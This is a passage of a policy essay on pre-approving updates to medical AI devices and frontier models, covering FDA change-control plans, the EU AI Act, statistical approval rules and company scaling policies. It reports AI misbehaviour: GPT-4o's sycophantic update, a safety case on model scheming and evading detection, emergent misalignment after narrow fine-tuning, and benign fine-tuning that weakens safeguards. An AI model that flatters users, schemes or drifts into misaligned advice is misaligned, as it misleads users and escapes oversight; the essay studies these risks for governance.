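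The plan's triggers were lenient. Version 1 had detected 41% of cases, so the 30% endpoint alone would have allowed a serious decline. The non-inferiority test provided most of the protection, but even that test would probably have passed an update that missed two or three more of the 83 patients with IPF. This may be acceptable for software that supports a doctor's diagnosis, but an update could meet the agreed triggers and still perform worse than the previous version.

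The researchers tested version 2 on the same patients as version 1, which makes the comparison more precise because differences between groups of patients can't affect it. They kept these patients out of the training data. But developers who know how one version performed on a test may choose a design that happens to suit that test, and the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. An outsider would have difficulty checking whether this happened here, because IMVARIA, one of the authors' affiliations, keeps the full design and training procedure private.

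### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, JAMA Health Forum) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The researchers also looked at how much manufacturers had reported about those plans. They counted four recommended elements, treating the arrangements for notifying users as a separate item:

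- 90% reported a list of modifications.
- 83% reported a modification protocol.
- 74% reported a plan for notifying users.
- 72% reported an impact assessment.

Overall, 72% of the 43 plans (about 31) reported all four elements. The remaining dozen may still be complete, because the FDA sees the whole plan while the public sees only a summary. Outsiders can't tell whether an element is missing from the plan or only from the summary.

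Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and suspect that manufacturers face unidentified barriers. Some manufacturers may have little use for a plan because minor changes don't require a new application.

Almarie and colleagues had earlier found a much higher rate of 16.7%, or 28 plans among 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024, only 15 would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint that covers devices up to April 2026, found 22 plans from 2025 in radiology alone.

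The results most likely differ because the researchers used different records. Almarie and colleagues checked the FDA's decision summaries for plans by hand, while Dabek and colleagues worked from FDA databases. These sources often conflict. The preprint's researchers had to resolve discrepancies between the FDA's database and its summaries for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans. They also found only 12 such devices from all years other than 2025, whereas Almarie and colleagues had counted 15 in 2024 alone, so the earlier study probably included some plans that the later ones left out.

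The lists of devices seem to differ too. Dabek and colleagues' total averages about 265 devices a year, well above the 168 that Almarie and colleagues found on the FDA's list in May 2025. A longer list would lower the percentage even if the number of plans stayed the same.

On either count, most AI devices have no plan. The conflicting records are themselves a problem, because a hospital may be unable to find out reliably whether the FDA has already permitted a manufacturer to change software the hospital uses. Summaries that mention a plan may still omit important details. Those in the preprint described no continuous performance monitoring and no preset conditions for retraining a model whose data had changed.

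### The pilot that assessed companies

Before Congress authorised PCCPs, the FDA tried another way to speed up the release of medical software. In 2017 it began a pilot called Software Precertification with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would assess how well a company developed, tested and monitored its software. Under the full programme, a company that did well could have released some lower-risk products without review and received a shorter review for others. In return, it would have monitored how its products performed in use and shared the results with the FDA.

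The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, after concluding that the approach was not practical under existing law. The law required the agency to judge devices, and a favourable assessment of the company could not replace this. A full programme would have needed new legislation. Congress changed the law three months later, but it authorised PCCPs, under which the FDA still reviews the device.

The main obstacle was legal, so the end of the pilot is weak evidence about whether well-run companies make safer products. The FDA still takes a manufacturer's record into account. For devices in its most demanding approval route, it must refuse a plan if the company's manufacturing controls don't meet the required standard. But good controls can't make up for a plan that the FDA finds unsafe.

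### The EU's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Before such a system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

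Article 43(4) also has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A provider that instead retrains a model in its own laboratory and releases a new version must rely on the broader words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23).

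These duties do not apply yet. The original Act set a date of 2 August 2026 for the uses on its high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The rules for medical devices could still change before then. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that the new regulation allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product laws already provide equivalent protection.

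The Act gives much less detail than the FDA's guidance. A provider must describe the planned changes in detail and explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. But the Act does not specify what results a new version must achieve, how to test it or what the provider must do if it fails. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still ambiguous and that no EU instrument is yet equivalent to the PCCP. EU bodies have begun to issue joint guidance on how the AI Act and the medical-device rules fit together.

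American manufacturers also have to work out some of the most important details themselves. According to Afdideh and colleagues, neither system settles which measurements should prompt an update or a return to an earlier version, or what the thresholds should be. They propose software that would sort each new version into one of four groups: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinicians for review, or reject. A separate alarm would warn if the version already in use may be unsafe.

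Researchers tried this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their software was set to reject any version of the model with a sensitivity below 65%, and to refer a version to clinicians if its sensitivity was more than 1.5 percentage points below that of the reference version. One update, which the researchers had deliberately trained on contaminated data, scored 70.2%. This was above the minimum but 2.1 points below the reference version's 72.3%, so the software referred it to clinicians. The thresholds were only illustrative, and the experiment tested whether the software followed its rules, not whether the rules would protect patients. But it shows that a plan can refer doubtful cases to people instead of having to pass or fail every version automatically.

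The EU's rule also differs in who does the first assessment. The Act's product route covers medical devices that already need an assessment by an independent body. For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. The provider could then define the permitted range, approve it and decide whether each new version falls within it, without an outside reviewer.

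Article 43(4) could cover a high-risk system that another company builds on a frontier model, but it does not offer pre-approval for the model itself, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, in Articles 51 to 56. Khan and Saeed point out that the model's developer may retrain or alter it, which can change how a medical system built on it behaves without any action by the hospital using the system. The company that built the medical system can hardly plan for such changes unless the model's developer tells it about them in advance.

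## Whether one analysis can cover later versions

Approval in advance works only if the limits a reviewer sets today will still make sense for later versions. Many updates may each do a little damage, or a single update may change the system in a way the reviewer never considered. Statisticians have studied gradual damage closely and found partial remedies. Sudden change is harder to plan for, especially in a general-purpose model.

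### Small losses that add up

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 on a safety test, and each update may score up to 2 points less than the version before it. Ten updates can then take the score down to 70 without breaking the rule. If every update must instead score within 2 points of the original version, the score can't fall below 88.

A fixed comparison doesn't protect later improvements. If updates raise the score to 95, a later version could still be approved at 88. Comparing each update with both the original and the latest version, as the FDA expects under a PCCP, slows this decline but doesn't prevent it. The score could go from 95 to 93, 91 and then 89, with each version above 88 and within 2 points of the one before. A rule that compared each update with every version approved so far would stop the decline at 93.

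*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, requires a new registration for software retrained on new data if its performance differs from the last registered version's by a statistically significant amount. Because the comparison is always with the last registered version, an update that performs slightly worse doesn't lower the standard for the next one. But with few test patients, even a large decline may not be statistically significant, and the rule would then not require a new registration. The non-inferiority test in the Fibresolve plan avoids this problem, because an update fails if there is too little data to show that it is not much worse.

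### Automatic approval policies

The main formal study of gradual loss is *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), published the year the FDA first proposed PCCPs. Feng, Emerson and Simon treat an approval rule as a long series of statistical tests. They borrow the term "bio-creep" from drug research, where each new drug may be only slightly worse than the one it was compared with, but the latest is much worse than the first.

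In their model, a manufacturer proposes a new version at regular intervals. It may change anything except the device's intended use. A new version counts as acceptable relative to an older one if it is not worse by more than a set margin on any measure, and is better on at least one:

new score ≥ old score − margin, on every measure

new score > old score, on at least one measure

The second condition does not rule out a steady decline. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a manufacturer could propose a version with 2.5 points less sensitivity and 1.25 points more specificity, then one with 1.25 points more sensitivity and 2.5 points less specificity. Each version would be acceptable compared with the one before it, but after both updates sensitivity and specificity would each be 1.25 points lower.

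Repeated submissions also raise the risk of approving an unacceptable version by chance. A test at the usual 5% level approves an unacceptable version up to 5% of the time. If a manufacturer submits 20 unacceptable versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one is approved can be as high as 64%. Few companies could run 20 drug trials to get a lucky result, but software updates are quick and cheap to produce.

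Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- **Fixed** keeps the original version and approves no updates.
- **Blind** approves every update.
- **Reset** compares each update with the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the original version.
- **BAC** (bad approval count) compares each update with every approved version and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
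- **BABR** (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons but tolerates more errors from a manufacturer whose versions keep improving.

A bad approval here means approving a version that is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. In the simulations, BAC kept the expected number of bad approvals to at most 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps. It gives each new version a share of an error budget, equal to the version's permitted chance of wrongful approval, and that share becomes available again once the version's tests have left the window. If a version arrives at every step and the budget is divided evenly, each one gets an error rate of a little over 1% instead of 5%.

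BABR limits a ratio:

expected bad approvals ÷ (1 + expected number of new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that tested better than the previous benchmark, so proven improvements give the manufacturer a larger error budget. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two nearly equivalent versions. BABR also limits how often a version wrongly becomes a benchmark.

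In one simulation, the manufacturer repeatedly made the kind of trade described above, so its versions slowly got worse. In another, its versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates improve, then rise and fall |
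|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset lost about 7 points in the first simulation, after approving roughly nine updates. Baseline prevented that loss, but in the second simulation it approved many versions that were worse than ones already in use, because the new versions still beat the weak original. Which of these two simple rules works better depends on what the manufacturer will submit, which a reviewer can't know in advance. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

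Their caution means that good updates reach patients later. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, and most updates were improvements. Blind and BAC both ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the average over the whole period was 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC.

### When the patients change

BAC and BABR limit errors only if the patients and the source of the data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a setting in which the relative quality of versions kept changing. Each proposed version was worse on average than the one in use, but some looked better at the time of testing. BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original version would have given 77.3%. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that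 still limit errors when the data change over time.

Monitoring can give some warning that the original analysis no longer fits. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether their software could detect when patient data came from a different hospital. It detected every change and raised no false alarms with batches of at least 500 patients, but was much less reliable with 25. The software checks only the data going into a model, so it would miss a change in what those data mean, such as a new treatment that makes a once-dangerous blood result harmless.

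Even with stable data, automatic approval can't continue forever. If the window never ended, BAC would use up its error budget without recovering any of it, until it could approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between. This supports giving every pre-approval an expiry date, though two years would be far too long for a frontier model, whose developer may release several successors in one year.

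### The EU's shortcut for similar models

A provision in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also involves comparing new models with a reference version. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that has signed the Code must assess a model's "systemic risks" before putting it on the market. These risks include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, manipulation of large numbers of people, and loss of human control over the model. The company may skip parts of this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. It makes the comparison separately for each risk.

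A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- The company has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the EU's AI Office. A model already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 doesn't need this assessment.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
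- There is no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous capability, the model scores no higher than the reference. The company may disregard negligible differences and small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
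- There is no known difference in the model's capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially, and no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

If a model qualifies, the company need not have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also need not update the report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models.

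The company must still assess the model itself, decide that its risks are acceptable and explain to the AI Office why it qualifies. The provision therefore reduces the work of reviewing each release but doesn't grant permission in advance. The Code also requires a new full assessment before the company releases a deliberate change to a model already on the market, if the added training, tools or computing power undermine the company's original case for the model's safety.

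The conditions depend heavily on what the company knows and can foresee. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they may find differences the company doesn't know about, yet the company can skip outside evaluation once it concludes that nothing important has changed. The text also doesn't expressly prevent a company from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next. If the AI Office accepted this, small increases in risk could add up, as they do under Reset.

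When a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time unless its own risks become unacceptable. In the invented coding assistant example, the regulator instead withdrew the approval as soon as evidence showed the original score was misleading.

### How long a safety case stays valid

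In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that scheming on that scale would take both great skill at avoiding detection and an understanding of the model's own situation, and its tests suggested that the model lacked them. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for "immediate successors" within four months.

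Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, criticise this limit because it isn't tied to anything measurable. The argument also depends on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which DeepMind is actively trying to build. A model that understands its situation is a more useful agent, and good planning helps it both complete tasks and avoid being noticed. A successor could therefore invalidate the argument as soon as it is trained, even if the time limit has not passed.

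In its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model stays below a warning threshold for a dangerous capability, models the company develops before the next scheduled tests will too.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state which model version, uses and capability levels it covers. It should also name the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats. They argue that evidence about one version guarantees nothing about the next unless the developer controls changes carefully and repeats the relevant tests. They cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose established software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 after a faulty configuration update.

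A rule that every model update requires a new assessment would, taken literally, make conditional pre-approval impossible. A workable scheme would have to distinguish updates that need only a few repeated tests from those that require reassessing the whole argument, which the review doesn't do.

The review took six people about one day a week over three months, which is most of the four months for which DeepMind expected its argument to hold. A full-time team could work faster. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, so the gaps they found don't necessarily show that its release process was inadequate.

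### A routine update that went wrong

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update looked routine to OpenAI, which had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year and expected this one to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users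 had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

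The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

If OpenAI had agreed in advance to release any GPT-4o update that passed these tests, this one would have qualified. A reviewer could have approved each change separately and still missed their combined effect. For this reason, the FDA requires manufacturers to consider planned changes together. That is much easier with two changes to an alarm than with several changes to how a chatbot learns what people like.

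The case is also evidence against relying on per-release review, because OpenAI reviewed this release and got it wrong. But its human testers noticed something that no test was measuring, and a reviewer with the power to delay the launch could have acted on their concern. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches on the basis of such impressions, even when the metrics are good. A list of numerical triggers fixed months earlier would not allow this unless a tester's concern could also send the update to a full review.

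### Narrow training with broad effects

In experiments, a single narrow change to a model's training has altered its behaviour far more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The new version also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans and sometimes giving violent advice. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), about 20% of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers intended. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

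The stated purpose of the code made a large difference. An earlier paper, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the same kind of insecure code was presented as material for teaching computer security. A reviewer who knew only that an update used "programming data" could not have told these two updates apart. The permitted range for the invented coding assistant has the same weakness, and neither of its triggers measures how the model behaves in ordinary conversation.

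Even reading all the training data may not reveal whether a model will become misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

Those experiments started with flawed code or a misaligned model, which a careful developer would try to avoid. But ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), standard fine-tuning on film reviews, school mathematics and news articles made models less safe. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless training in various languages affected safety unevenly across models and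 languages. The worst-affected model still became significantly more willing to comply with adversarial requests when it was retrained with gentler settings.

The largest effect was in models that process sound. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safeguards from below 10% to as much as 87%. The researchers chose the recordings most likely to cause such a rise, so the result is closer to a worst case than to a typical update.

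These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it happens in commercial updates. Many of the experiments used small, openly available models, and a frontier developer would normally add more safety training and test the result. The effects are often easy to measure once someone looks for them, but the right test isn't always obvious. The paper on *SafeTune* (2026), a set of tools for finding and repairing such damage, warns that a single safety benchmark doesn't reliably show how safe a model is.

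Some research suggests that reviewers may eventually be able to predict these changes. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the misbehaviour to a pattern of activity already present in the original model. When the researchers blocked this pattern during fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. A reviewer could in principle require this precaution in every update. However, the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they wanted to prevent, while a reviewer has to anticipate kinds that nobody has seen yet.

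### Why a general-purpose model is harder to cover

A narrow device such as Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can usually establish the right answer, so a reviewer still knows what to measure after a large technical change. For such a device, one analysis can reasonably cover several later versions if the manufacturer compares them with a fixed reference, limits errors across the whole series and watches for changes in the patients.

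A general-purpose model has no equivalent short list of measures. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety cases assume a clearly defined system with known ways of failing. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and many of its tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Feng and colleagues' policies can limit a decline only on measures that someone has chosen, so they would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery, which nobody was measuring.

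Adding more tests helps, but it also makes harmless updates more likely to fail. Suppose a reviewer requires an update to pass 100 independent tests, and each test wrongly fails a harmless update 5% of the time. Only about 0.6% of harmless updates would pass them all. The reviewer could make each test more lenient, which would let more harmful changes through, or collect much more data for each test, which would use up some of the time pre-approval was supposed to save.

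The range of changes approved in advance for a general-purpose model therefore has to be much narrower than in a PCCP. It might cover small amounts of further training on the same underlying model for a few months, and exclude new training rewards like the one based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Even then, the experiments with film reviews and school mathematics suggest that describing an update as harmless is weak evidence that it will be, so most of the assurance has to come from testing the finished version.

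Reviewers can predict the effects of limits on access more reliably than the effects of training. If the software around the coding assistant blocks its internet access, the assistant can't attack other computers directly, even if an update makes it more willing to. But it could still write harmful code that a customer then runs, so the reviewer would also have to consider where the assistant's output goes.

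## Whether triggers track risk

The second premise of the case for conditional pre-approval is that a version that meets its triggers is about as safe as one that would pass a fresh review. Nobody can measure risk directly, so every trigger measures something else that should rise and fall with it. Company policies and proposals contain five main candidates:

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can observe it |
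|---|---|---|
| Capability score | How well the model does on chosen tasks | Anyone with enough access to run the tests |
| Multiple of training compute | How much more computing went into this model than into the reference version | The developer, or an outsider who can see its records |
| Elapsed time | How long ago the last full review took place | Everyone |
| Forecast probability | How likely a forecaster thinks a particular harm is | Everyone, if the forecaster publishes it, but few can check the reasoning |
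| Outside event | A change in the world, such as a rival's release | Everyone can see the release, but few can see the rival's safeguards |

Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to check but the least informative about danger. A forecast addresses the danger most directly, but reviewers may have to wait years to learn whether it was accurate.

### What a capability score can show

Anthropic has tried several of these triggers and published its reasons for changing them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, committed the company to specific safeguards if its models reached certain capability thresholds. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected.

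The main example was biology, where Anthropic's models had begun to pass most of the tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are already available.

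Anthropic responded to the doubt by treating its models as though they had crossed the threshold, and it switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025. That works for a tripwire because doubt leads to more protection. A permission trigger would do the same by sending every doubtful version to a full review. If frontier models are in the doubtful range most of the time, nearly every release would need a full review and pre-approval would save very little.

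A threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company said that ruling out such automation was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

The threshold that replaced this one concerns the pace of AI progress. It is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its expected rate and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) clarifies that the second condition is not met when progress stays steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere, since the trend might continue. This choice is defensible, but it means that the same amount of automation could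 cross the threshold in one year and not in another.

### How often luck decides

Even a well-chosen test gives the wrong answer some of the time. Suppose a reviewer will accept a model that succeeds at no more than 20% of some class of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into practice servers. The trigger is at most 10 successes in 50 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 25% should fail, but it will sometimes have a lucky run:

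P(at most 10 successes in 50, true rate 25%) ≈ 26%

If the developer releases five such models and the verifier tests each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵ ≈ 78%

The reviewer could make the trigger stricter or use more tasks. The table compares both changes with the original rule and adds a model with a true rate of 15%, which ought to pass.

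| Rule | 25% model passes | At least one of five 25% models passes | 15% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 of 50 | 26% | 78% | 88% |
| At most 7 of 50 | 5% | 21% | 52% |
| At most 100 of 500 | About 0.5% | Under 3% | Over 99% |

The stricter limit blocks most of the dangerous models, but also about half of the acceptable ones. Using ten times as many tasks fixes both problems. This is feasible when a computer can set and mark the tasks, but unworkable when each task requires watching an amateur work through a laboratory procedure.

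The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. A verifier who reused the same 50 tasks would get correlated results, because if one model happens to do poorly on those tasks, its successors probably will too. The chance of at least one wrongful pass would then be lower, but the first would often be followed by several more.

### Training compute and elapsed time

A developer can avoid some of this testing by asking first whether a model differs enough from the last one to need it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

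- The model had gained the equivalent of at least four times the "Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

The policy required no further testing of a model that met neither condition, although the executive responsible for the policy could still order an assessment. For the dangers the policy covered, Anthropic had in effect pre-approved its own release of such models.

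Effective Compute counts better algorithms as well as extra computing. A model has four times the Effective Compute of an earlier one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the earlier one would have with four times the training computation. The developer has to estimate this from its own training data, and Anthropic called the method an open research question. An outsider could more easily check the raw number of computing operations, but that number leaves out better algorithms.

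Neither version of the measure counts everything that makes a model more dangerous. Better prompting and new tools, for example, can make it more dangerous without further training. Anthropic had no good way to measure such improvements, so it used a trigger based on time.

The fourfold and six-month limits were roughly matched. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase each year. Together these make about a twelvefold annual increase. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

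Progress isn't steady, though, so a trigger based on time alone can miss an important change. A six-month clock that started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 would still have been running in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and decided that the model needed the stricter safeguards.

A shorter interval between assessments can make testing less thorough. The first version of the policy required a full assessment every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and later explained that the deadline had pushed its teams to test frequently rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. Some tests in the policy's first year also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, partly to avoid such rushed work. If a release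 trigger depends on hurried tests, it will tend to err towards approval, because testers with little time are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model doesn't have.

### From thresholds to Risk Reports

In the same October 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to pre-approve them. Instead, its staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, using the best evidence at the time. This is an awkward precedent for conditional pre-approval, which needs the reviewer and the developer to agree on a test method months before using it.

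Version 3 went further, committing Anthropic from February 2026 to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. In it, the company assesses the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify it. Version 3.4, from July 2026, lets a report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add last-minute changes.

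Alongside these reports, Anthropic still assesses new models at release and publishes system cards for them. It must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy sets no number for "significantly", so the company's judgement has replaced the factor of four. Judgement can account for things a formula leaves out, but an outsider can't easily show that the company got it wrong.

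Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the thresholds were ambiguous, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the most demanding safeguards on its own. Only the first bears on whether thresholds track risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, discusses another reason that does. Under the old policy, Anthropic faced very costly safeguards or even a pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. This gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing, which could give a misleading picture of the risk. A developer under conditional pre-approval has the same incentive every time it calculates a score near the limit, which is another reason to have an independent verifier.

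Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They later came to favor it on balance, partly because they had doubted the company would ever pause.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic still suggests that a developer might analyse a broad category of models once instead of analysing each release. But it wants the developer to make a strong argument for safety, and independent bodies to decide whether that argument is good enough. It doesn't propose approving releases automatically based on a list of scores.

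Periodic reports can also be wrong for months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in its August 2026 report. The company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models. No capability score would have revealed this, because the fault was in how the company ran its filters. A trigger that depends on a safeguard has to include a check that the safeguard is on wherever people use the model.

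### When a rival releases first

Some company policies let a competitor's behaviour change what counts as safe enough. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version's broader exception, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer without equivalent safeguards crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

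OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

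Both clauses rest on the idea of marginal risk, the danger a new model adds beyond that of existing models. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. But the rival's release is no evidence that the second model is safe, because the second model may have different weaknesses or reach people who never used the first.

The clauses also make the least careful competitor a reference point for everyone else. That could allow the same slow decline across companies that Feng and colleagues' Reset policy allowed across updates. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival, which limits the decline, but that limit drops if the rival weakens its safeguards.

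Anthropic's current policy mostly works in the other direction. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall protection and delay its own development until it does. It makes a similar promise if it has a clear lead. If a rival has found a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from demanding safeguards that it could relax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it is well ahead.

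Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of these situations applies. Most of the safeguards behind a public launch are not themselves public. An outside event is therefore a poor reason to permit a release, but a much better reason to withdraw permission, as the regulator did in the coding assistant example.

### Forecasts of harm

Another limitation of capability tests is that they detect an ability only once a model has it. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes basing regulation on the probability of future harm instead.

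A government agency or an outside body would build several forecasting systems from frontier models. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer's plans went ahead. If the estimate rose too high, the regulator would pause development, and people could carry out a full safety audit. Development would resume once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

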